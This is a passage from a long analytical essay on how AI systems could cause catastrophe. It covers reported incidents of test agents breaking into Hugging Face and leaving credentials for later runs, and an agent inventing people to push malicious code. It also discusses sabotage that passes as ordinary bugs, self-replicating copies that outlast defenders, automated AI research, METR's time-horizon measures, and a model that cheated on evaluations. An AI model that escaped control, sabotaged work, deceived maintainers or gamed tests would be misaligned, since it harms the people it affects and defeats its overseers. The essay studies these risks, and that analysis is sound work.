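The July incident at OpenAI did involve real defenders. After reaching the internet, the agents looked for answers to their test problems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one machine there to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) puts the total at tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they broke in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack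 Hugging Face*.

OpenAI was slower, detecting suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, and connecting it to Hugging Face the next day. By July 23 it had shut down the workloads of the model family responsible, apart from one version that staff found later. Defenders can therefore end an intrusion quickly and still take much longer to find out who is behind it. However, the agents were trying to solve a test and had no evident plan to survive, so their removal doesn't show how hard it would be to remove agents that had one.

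### Slow sabotage and influence inside an organization

A model that already works for a company has computers and permission to act, and it doesn't need money to keep running. It could put flaws into code, distort research results or steer managers toward bad decisions. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a 2024 post, describes this danger from AI well short of superintelligence. The post followed Anthropic's paper *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, which tested whether models could mislead people about a decision, slip bugs into code, hide their abilities or weaken oversight.

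Sabotage can go on for years even if each act takes only minutes. In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency, issued a manual that told ordinary workers how to slow an organization down, for example by referring every matter to a committee. No worker needed to know an overall plan. Copies of one model could have a similar effect without sharing memory, because they have the same tendencies and might make the same kind of "mistake" thousands of times.

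This weakens the case that sabotage needs long autonomy, but a steady tendency to sabotage is imprecise. A saboteur with a specific goal, such as controlling a company's next model, has to notice what has changed and avoid undoing its earlier work. Many of these tasks depend on judgment and give the saboteur little feedback, though the company may also be unable to tell a sabotaged research plan from an honest but bad one.

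Repeated sabotage also increases the risk of discovery. If each act has an independent 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that 100 acts all go unnoticed is about 37%. A company that discovers sabotage by a model can replace every copy, rather than removing one person as it would with a human saboteur. The model's main protection against discovery is that a deliberate bug often looks like an ordinary one.

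Gaining influence takes longer than sabotage because it depends on other people's trust. For example, somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a small but widely used open-source project, then became one of its maintainers and added a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins were half a second slower than usual.

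In July 2026, an AI agent attempted something similar in a few days. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused. AISI's staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The agent worked much faster than Jia Tan, but faster work does not speed up trust by the same amount.

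An AI inside a company may not need to earn trust this way. Managers give more responsibility to models that perform well, so the AI could gain influence without planning to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also describes accumulating risks, such as people's growing dependence on AI, that require no single system to misbehave. These processes may last for decades even if no AI acts autonomously for more than a short time.

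METR's study of rogue deployments left out this kind of indirect undermining of human control. Its finding that rogue deployments were not robust is therefore little reassurance about a model that deliberately does its assigned work badly without ever going rogue in METR's sense.

### How a long pathway can become shorter

The nine-month runaway described earlier was one agent that had to do everything itself. An AI could avoid much of that work with a human accomplice, many copies of itself or a new software flaw.

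An AI with a committed human accomplice might need to act only in short sessions, but the accomplice has to remain loyal and undetected for as long as the operation lasts. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* notes that the attacker may be the AI, a rogue insider, an outside hacker or several of these together. An insider could copy the weights, and anyone with a registered business could rent computers and open a bank account, so the AI would not have to pass the identity checks that the models in RepliBench had difficulty passing. Palisade's researchers also distinguish worms that people launch from agents that replicate on their own initiative.

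**Many short-lived copies.** No single copy has to survive for long if it can replace itself in time. Let R be the average number of new copies that each one makes before defenders remove it. If R is below 1, the population eventually dies out. If R is above 1, it may grow, though it can still die out early by bad luck. In a simple model where every copy acts independently and the number of new copies varies at random around R (a Poisson distribution), the chance q that descendants of one copy die out is the smallest solution of

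q = e^(R(q − 1)).

For R = 1.5, the chance that one copy's line dies out is about 42%. If ten copies start out separately, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.42 raised to the power 10, or less than 1 in 5,000. The population could continue for years even if each copy lasted only a day.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested an AI-driven worm on an isolated network, and the results support the general idea. Single agents were unreliable at breaking into machines, but other copies could keep trying the difficult targets until an attack worked. The argument is weaker, however, because copies of one model are not independent. A security update that stops one copy may stop all of them, pushing R below 1 everywhere at once.

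Agents can also pass on their progress without passing on their weights. At OpenAI, separate runs left one another notes, tools and stolen credentials. On July 19, agents from a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. AISI's test agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. In both incidents the activity outlasted any one agent's part in it, so limiting the length of each run would not by itself have limited the whole operation.

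The group still has to act correctly over a long time, but it can lose members and repeat failed work. Working in relay is much easier than one unbroken run if the agents can tell which of their predecessors' notes are right. Otherwise, they may pass on errors as well as progress.

A new flaw in widely used software could give an AI control of thousands of computers in a day. The AI would then need one discovery and a short burst of activity instead of months of gradual growth. The Conficker worm, which involved no AI, exploited a Windows flaw to infect millions of computers in 2008 and 2009. Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared, but many owners hadn't installed it. Hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected several years later.

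Conficker is good evidence that software can persist for years without planning. It is weaker evidence that a large AI model could do the same, because such a model needs powerful processors and may slow a computer enough for its owner to notice. The worm also caused no catastrophe, and an AI that survived on scattered, neglected machines would not necessarily be able to do anything more.

### Whether one success can ever be enough

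The best argument against these shortcuts is that a runaway AI has to keep surviving active opposition, whereas a mathematical problem only has to be solved once. An AI that avoids investigators one day has to avoid them again the next, when they know more. If defenders had a 2% chance each day of ending its operation, the AI would have about a 55% chance of lasting 30 days, but only a 0.4% chance of lasting nine months.

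On this view, each shortcut postpones the problem. An accomplice may confess, defenders can study one captured copy to find the rest, and owners can fix the flaw. OpenAI took its compromised software service offline on July 5 and blocked the routes the agents had used. By July 9, agents had found another way through the same software to the internet. They had to succeed again to do this, and would have needed further successes if OpenAI had kept looking.

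Skeptics say that the argument assumes determined and coordinated defenders. A daily risk of 2% is plausible for one group of rented machines but perhaps not for a million household devices in a hundred countries. Zhou and Freeman note that a replicator spread across such devices would have no central point to shut off. Defenders may also fail to recognize the problem. At OpenAI, a security tool flagged unusual activity on June 27, and staff traced it to the agents but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

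The two sides disagree partly because they imagine different outcomes. In one, the AI has to hold power over people who want that power back, so it must keep winning for as long as they resist. In the other, the AI needs only enough time to do one irreversible thing, and it doesn't matter whether it survives afterward. An AI with a 2% daily risk of shutdown has a 98% chance of surviving a one-day attack. But to be catastrophic, such an attack would have to do far more damage in a day than any cyberattack so far, or use a weapon that somebody had already designed and built.

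## Automated AI research, and the pathways sorted

In automated AI research, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. An AI that can't yet find a deep idea or work alone for months might gain either ability this way. The research harms nobody directly, but it could make the other pathways possible sooner and leave people less time to prepare.

### Why research on AI makes both demands

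Suppose a team wants a model to learn more from the same amount of text. Somebody has to come up with an idea that might work, such as a new rule for adjusting the weights, and this may require insight. Somebody also has to judge whether that idea deserves the team's time more than twenty others do.

Somebody then has to write the code, try it on small models, find out why one run crashed, and repeat the comparison on larger models. Hardly any of this needs a new idea, but a mistake in an early measurement can distort every later decision.

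AI is much better at running experiments than at making research decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. Similarly, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

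A good score on a research problem doesn't show whether the AI had a deep idea. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) describes a study in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. After a combined 800 hours of work, which cost $18,000, they scored 97%, compared with 23% for human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, so the copies could try many methods and keep whatever raised the score.

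### The feedback loop

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, breaks the loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). More capable models supply more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models.

**From capability to research labor.** Duration of autonomy matters most here. Suppose checking an agent's work takes a person 15 minutes. One person can then keep about four agents busy if each can work for an hour between checks, and about 160 if each can work for 40 hours. At that point judgment becomes scarce, because someone has to find worthwhile work for 160 agents. The agents also need computing power to run, which they may have to share with the experiments.

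**From labor to total effort.** Computing power could limit this stage most directly, because researchers have to test their ideas. If a company can run only 100 experiments a week and gets ten times as many proposals, most of the extra ones will wait in a queue. Better judgment can partly make up for the shortage. If researchers choose experiments well enough to raise the success rate from one in 20 to one in five, they will find 20 improvements a week instead of five with the same computers. Reliability helps too, since a bug can waste an expensive run.

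**From effort to capability.** Depth of insight matters most at this stage. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work unless somebody has an idea that makes new easy improvements possible. Training models to reason before answering was such an idea. Computing power can also limit this stage, because some methods show their advantage only in large models, and researchers who can't train models that large may never discover that those methods work.

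A simple model shows how the stages combine when computing power is fixed. Let efficiency be the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency multiplies research labor by 2^a, each doubling of labor multiplies effort by 2^b, and each doubling of all the effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^c. Progress then speeds up if

a × b × c > 1.

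With a = 2, b = 0.55 and c = 1, the product is 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. If b is 0.45 instead, the product is 0.9 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. A modest difference in how strongly computing power limits research can therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use.

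METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
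| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later gain, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models, which the public can't use, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once without a lasting change of pace.

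METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR is substantially uncertain about this and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

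Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

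METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material, so the redactions do not mean that Anthropic wrote the findings. METR also criticized the company where it disagreed. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

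After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist used a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* to propose another cause for Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI coding agents, which were still weak. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

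This fits the public scores well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's attribution to AI rests largely on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see, so the comment doesn't refute it, but METR's readers can't use that evidence to rule out the comment either.

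Future scores may help distinguish a strong feedback loop, which should make progress speed up again, from a one-time gain from reasoning training, which should leave progress at its new pace. But a steady pace would not show which explanation is right, because AI may have to contribute more and more to keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

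Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) why a doubling of progress implies a much larger gain in research labor.

Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose compute and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, efficiency must contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If efficiency used to contribute twice as much as compute, it must improve two and a half times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

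Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If this and labor matter equally, then

research effort = √(labor × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling effort takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and gives a very uncertain estimate of about ten times the labor. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

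Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as AI being as useful to the company as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Ten times the labor is meant here in the same sense, which is stricter than ten times as many people, because more people would have to coordinate with one another. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing even a fourfold acceleration when the company first reported such a figure, so staff impressions are weak evidence for an estimate of ten.

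Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that a company whose researchers have sped up has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If both inputs double, progress doubles, but doubling labor alone would multiply it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. AI would then account for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli similarly concludes that AI's share at Anthropic is below 50%. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't refute this conclusion, because a company can expand its experiments without making its main training runs grow faster.

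The dispute matters for the feedback loop because Davidson had read METR's finding as evidence that extra labor can speed up research even if computing power grows no faster. He thought it ruled out the strongest view of bottlenecks, in which the scarcer input sets the pace. If research compute also grew faster, his inference is much weaker. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their computing power. These figures could help resolve the dispute if they separated experiments from final training runs.

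Davidson now thinks that capability produces much more research labor than he had believed. He is much surer that full automation will come soon than that progress will keep accelerating afterward. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks society could not handle.

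### A controlled test on one research task

METR's assessment compares a company with its own past, when its staff, methods and computers were all different. A small experiment avoids that problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose.

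People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it less likely that the better model went to better researchers. But the study was a pilot, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

The test compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. Four successive 1.8-fold gains would multiply to about tenfold, but they would match Cotra's estimate only if all research sped up as much as work on this script. That is unlikely, because this task had a clear goal, a clock could quickly check progress, and nobody had to decide whether a faster script was worth having. The result also doesn't separate the two abilities, since Fable 5 may have suggested cleverer changes or just made fewer mistakes.

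### Could small improvements replace a deep idea?

A company might not need any deep idea if it could find enough small ones. A hundred improvements of 3% each would make a system about 19 times as efficient if their gains all multiply. An ordinary engineer might be able to find each one, and an AI could test them one at a time, as a mathematician does with a proof checker.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, shows how much small gains can add up. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to about three in around 20 steps, which increased speed by an average of about 14% each. Some steps were routine engineering, while others used new methods, such as an optimizer called Muon.

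*Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* points out two ways the contest represents an AI company's research poorly. The contestants' model has 124 million parameters, and changes that improve it may not improve a model with more than 100 billion. Pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, is also only one part of building a modern AI, so gains there may not combine neatly with gains elsewhere.

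Small improvements are also expensive to confirm. Suppose results vary by chance by about 2% between training runs. Researchers would then need about 32 runs each of the old and new versions to detect a 1% improvement with reasonable confidence, while a 10% improvement would usually be clear after one run of each. An AI can propose thousands of tiny changes for almost nothing, but somebody still has to pay for the runs to test them, and nobody can afford 64 runs at the largest scale.

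Gundlach and colleagues found a large gain from transformers, which suggests that a few larger ideas matter a great deal. A search that kept only changes that immediately improved small models might have missed most of that gain.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of a more recent case, the unusually large advance in its Mythos Preview model in spring 2026. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. Anthropic admitted that it could not support this claim well in public because the details were confidential. The models available then were also weaker than current ones, so the case is weak evidence about whether AI could make a similar advance now.

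Small improvements can therefore probably keep progress going for a while, but they are unlikely to replace every larger idea. The need for larger ideas may not block the pathway, because people can supply them. An AI company already employs researchers who want to do so, whereas a runaway model has to find an accomplice. AI could also find larger ideas by wide search, as it did in mathematics, though only where testing an idea takes few enough resources. If somebody found a fundamentally better learning algorithm, the single-algorithm scenario could begin inside a large company.

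Small improvements also reduce how long an agent must work autonomously. When each change has its own test, if one agent fails, another can restart from the last working version, so no single agent has to act correctly for months. But tests miss some errors, and these can build up until a later experiment gives a misleading result, much as damage built up in the long software projects.

### The pathways sorted

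In the table below, depth is low if specialists already know everything the pathway needs, medium if they could probably find the missing idea with some effort, and high if most would fail to find it. Duration is low if the AI works without human help for up to about a day at a time, medium if for up to a few weeks, and high if for longer. For groups of copies, duration refers to the whole group. A range means that the depth or duration needed depends on a disputed assumption or on how the attacker proceeds. Confidence refers to the placement, not to whether the pathway would work.

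The developer has authorized automated AI research and can see it happening, so exposure here means someone noticing that something has gone wrong with the work.

| Pathway | Hardest idea | Checker | Dependent steps | Who takes them | AI's exposure | Depth / duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking encryption | Probably new mathematics | Yes, a test key | Few to read messages, many to sabotage devices | People | One run | High / low | Medium, as the recent discoveries remain secret |
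| New pathogen | An untested design | Partial, in a laboratory | Many | People | Short sessions | High / low | Medium |
| Known pathogen | Nothing new | Partial, in a laboratory | Many | People | Short sessions over months | Low / low | High |
| Molecular nanotechnology | An entire new technology | None before building | Few in Yudkowsky's story, many if it takes experiments | People who don't know the plan | Hours to months | High / low to high | High for depth, low for duration |
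| New learning algorithm | A new general way to learn | Slow and possibly misleading | Years of research, then taking power | People, then the new AI | None at first, then as long as people resist | High / high | Low |
| Automated AI research | Disputed | Good for test scores, poor for directions | Very many, mostly repeatable | AI, with people setting directions | Constant, but authorized | Low to high / medium | Low |
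| Runaway model acting alone | Nothing new | Partial | Very many | AI | Months | Low / high | High |
| Runaway model with an accomplice | Nothing new | Partial | Many | AI and people | Short sessions, though the accomplice is exposed throughout | Low / low to medium | Medium |
| Many short-lived copies | Nothing new | Partial | Few per copy, many for the group | AI | Days per copy, months for the group | Low / high | Medium |
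| Mass infection through a new software flaw | The flaw | Yes, a test machine | Few to spread, unknown to cause a catastrophe | AI | A day to spread, possibly years afterward | Medium / low | Low |
| Rogue deployment inside a developer | Nothing new | Partial | Many | AI | Months, on monitored computers | Low / high | Medium |
| Long network intrusion | Some original security research | Yes for getting in, none for staying hidden | Many, with long waits | AI | Months or years | Medium / high | Medium |
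| Sabotage or influence inside an organization | Nothing new | None that is quick | Few if the acts are unconnected, many for a specific goal | AI | As long as the organization uses it | Low / low to high | Low |
| Polycrisis and other accumulating harms | Nothing new | None | Many, but in no single chain | People and many AIs | Long, and mostly in the open | Low / low | Medium |

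## What current evaluations measure

Evaluators can test only some of what the pathways require of an AI. Their most influential measure, METR's time horizon, combines depth and duration in a single number. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

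Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It has four steps.

1. **Time people.** METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. If nobody has a usable time, a researcher estimates one.

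2. **Run the model.** The model gets tools and generally the same instructions as the people, and usually attempts each task six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.

3. **Fit a curve.** METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when length is on a logarithmic scale:

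p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. Tasks that closely resemble many others in the suite count for less.

4. **Find the 50% point.** When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2 whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with h = 4 hours and β = 1, for example, has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, a 50% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

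METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates to estimate how quickly the horizon doubles.

### Why the number mixes depth and duration

Suppose two tasks each take a person ten hours. One is a set of 200 small repairs to a program, which take three minutes each and have to fit together. The other is a puzzle that takes nine and a half hours of thought to solve and half an hour to write up. METR's curve rates the two tasks as equally hard because they take the same time. An agent that always completes the repairs and never solves the puzzle has an average success rate of 50% on the pair, as does an agent with the opposite strengths. The first agent would be more worrying in the runaway case, and the second in the encryption case.

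Real results also suggest that task length leaves out something important. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed may have needed a harder idea or been difficult for some other reason, such as requiring a tool that the model used badly.

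METR excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people or copies of a model could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

Long tasks that can't be divided into shorter ones may be hard to find. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people can hardly ever divide a one-hour task, can often divide a month-long one, and nearly always should divide one that takes years. Cotra tentatively gives one example of a task that inherently takes a year, a mathematician's struggle with a hard conjecture, which takes that long because the idea is deep. If most long tasks can be divided, agents that reliably do two-week tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing the work and keeping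 good records. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team needs for it. This would improve the measure by discounting work that people can do in parallel, but it wouldn't separate depth from duration, because a long chain of dependent steps and a single very hard idea would both still take the team a long time.

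The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in 5.4 hours, so a 27-hour horizon is not evidence that an agent can run unattended for 27 hours. A runaway model would need to keep running for months of calendar time, however fast it worked.

The people METR times for comparison are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee who already knew the code could often finish sooner.

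### The November 2026 update

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

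At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold each year and would reach the LessWrong post's 2,000-hour threshold for a catastrophe in about 22 months, rather than the five years the post estimated. This estimate is still open to the objection that a year of labor may contain no single task that long.

It is less clear whether progress sped up during 2026, because estimates of the doubling time depend on which tasks and period they cover. The older figures below come from version 1.1 of METR's task suite, released in early 2026.

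| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| Original suite | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | Recent public models | About 110 days |

METR thinks the trend changed because the new tasks in version 1.1 differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The latest rate is much faster than the long-run rate but slower than the 89-day rate, so it doesn't establish a further acceleration.

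The update also covers tasks that require judgment and that no program can grade. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then graded. The researchers found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to grades quoted by Newsroom America. These ratings are a better guide than the finding that no design was useful, because they show the improvement as well as the remaining weakness.

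In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated arguments. The collection was one of five tasks that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. This kind of test rewards agreement with the raters, so a model with better judgment than theirs could lose marks for disagreeing with them.

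Models are improving on these tasks too, but nobody knows how fast. You can't calculate a doubling time from a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above". Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Weak judgment is not evidence of shallow insight. Specialists regularly design useful evaluations, which requires a sense of what is worth measuring but not a major discovery. In the same month that METR published these grades, an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The judgment results matter most for automated AI research and are of little use for assessing threats to encryption.

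### Doubts about the numbers

The biggest statistical problem is the shortage of long tasks. Version 1.1 contains 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the exact figure literally but still thought the model had clearly advanced, because it solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once.

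In March 2026, METR examined how much its 50% horizons depended on the choice of tasks and analysis. The results apply to the older suite, but any suite with few long tasks can have the same problems.

| Source of doubt | Possible effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually little change for others |
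| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading models, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |

Fitting a logistic curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Those failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which put the 50% point at a longer task length. Without them, the curve was steeper and reached 50% sooner.

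Measurements of how long a task takes humans are uncertain because people differ so much. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are especially likely to be overestimated, since overestimating a task's length moves it up the ranking.

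*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds that some corrections raise the models' horizons rather than lower them. METR's times come only from people who succeeded. Including failed attempts makes the tasks look harder, which raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

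The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is half as long too, but the horizons still double at the same rate. An error that varies with task length could change the trend, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data. The trend is therefore better established than any one model's horizon, at least for tasks like METR's.

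In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent framework. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the intended task, but getting around the rules of a test environment is closely related to what an intruder has to do.

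METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this difference by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the projects' own tests on 38% of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 pieces of its work by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. The four that had passed would still have needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, mostly to tests, documentation and style.

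That model is very old by the standards of December 2026, but company data still show a gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their employees gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam's extrapolations from METR's data at the same success rate are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

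Critics replied that Naam's extrapolation may use the wrong index, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could lower the internal figures a lot. But OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so the difference is probably real even if Naam's ratios are too large.

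How much these limits matter depends on the threat pathway. Code that steals passwords doesn't need good documentation, so some of the failures in METR's 2025 study would not hinder an attack. But a runaway model that has to argue with a suspicious cloud provider faces the sort of messy problem that METR's tasks leave out. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) points out that its suite has no tasks with repeated interaction between the model and a person. The suite therefore can't show whether a model with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

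METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between fields, and its test suite consists mainly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. A 27-hour horizon on that suite may therefore not apply to running a fraud business or troubleshooting a virus culture. METR also doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the figure people most want for long chains of dependent steps, because it can't yet measure one well. Doing so would require many very short tasks, and one faulty task could distort the result.

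### Software projects that take people weeks

Well-specified coding projects let evaluators test much longer work. In MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original and compare the results. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, a task the researchers guessed would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

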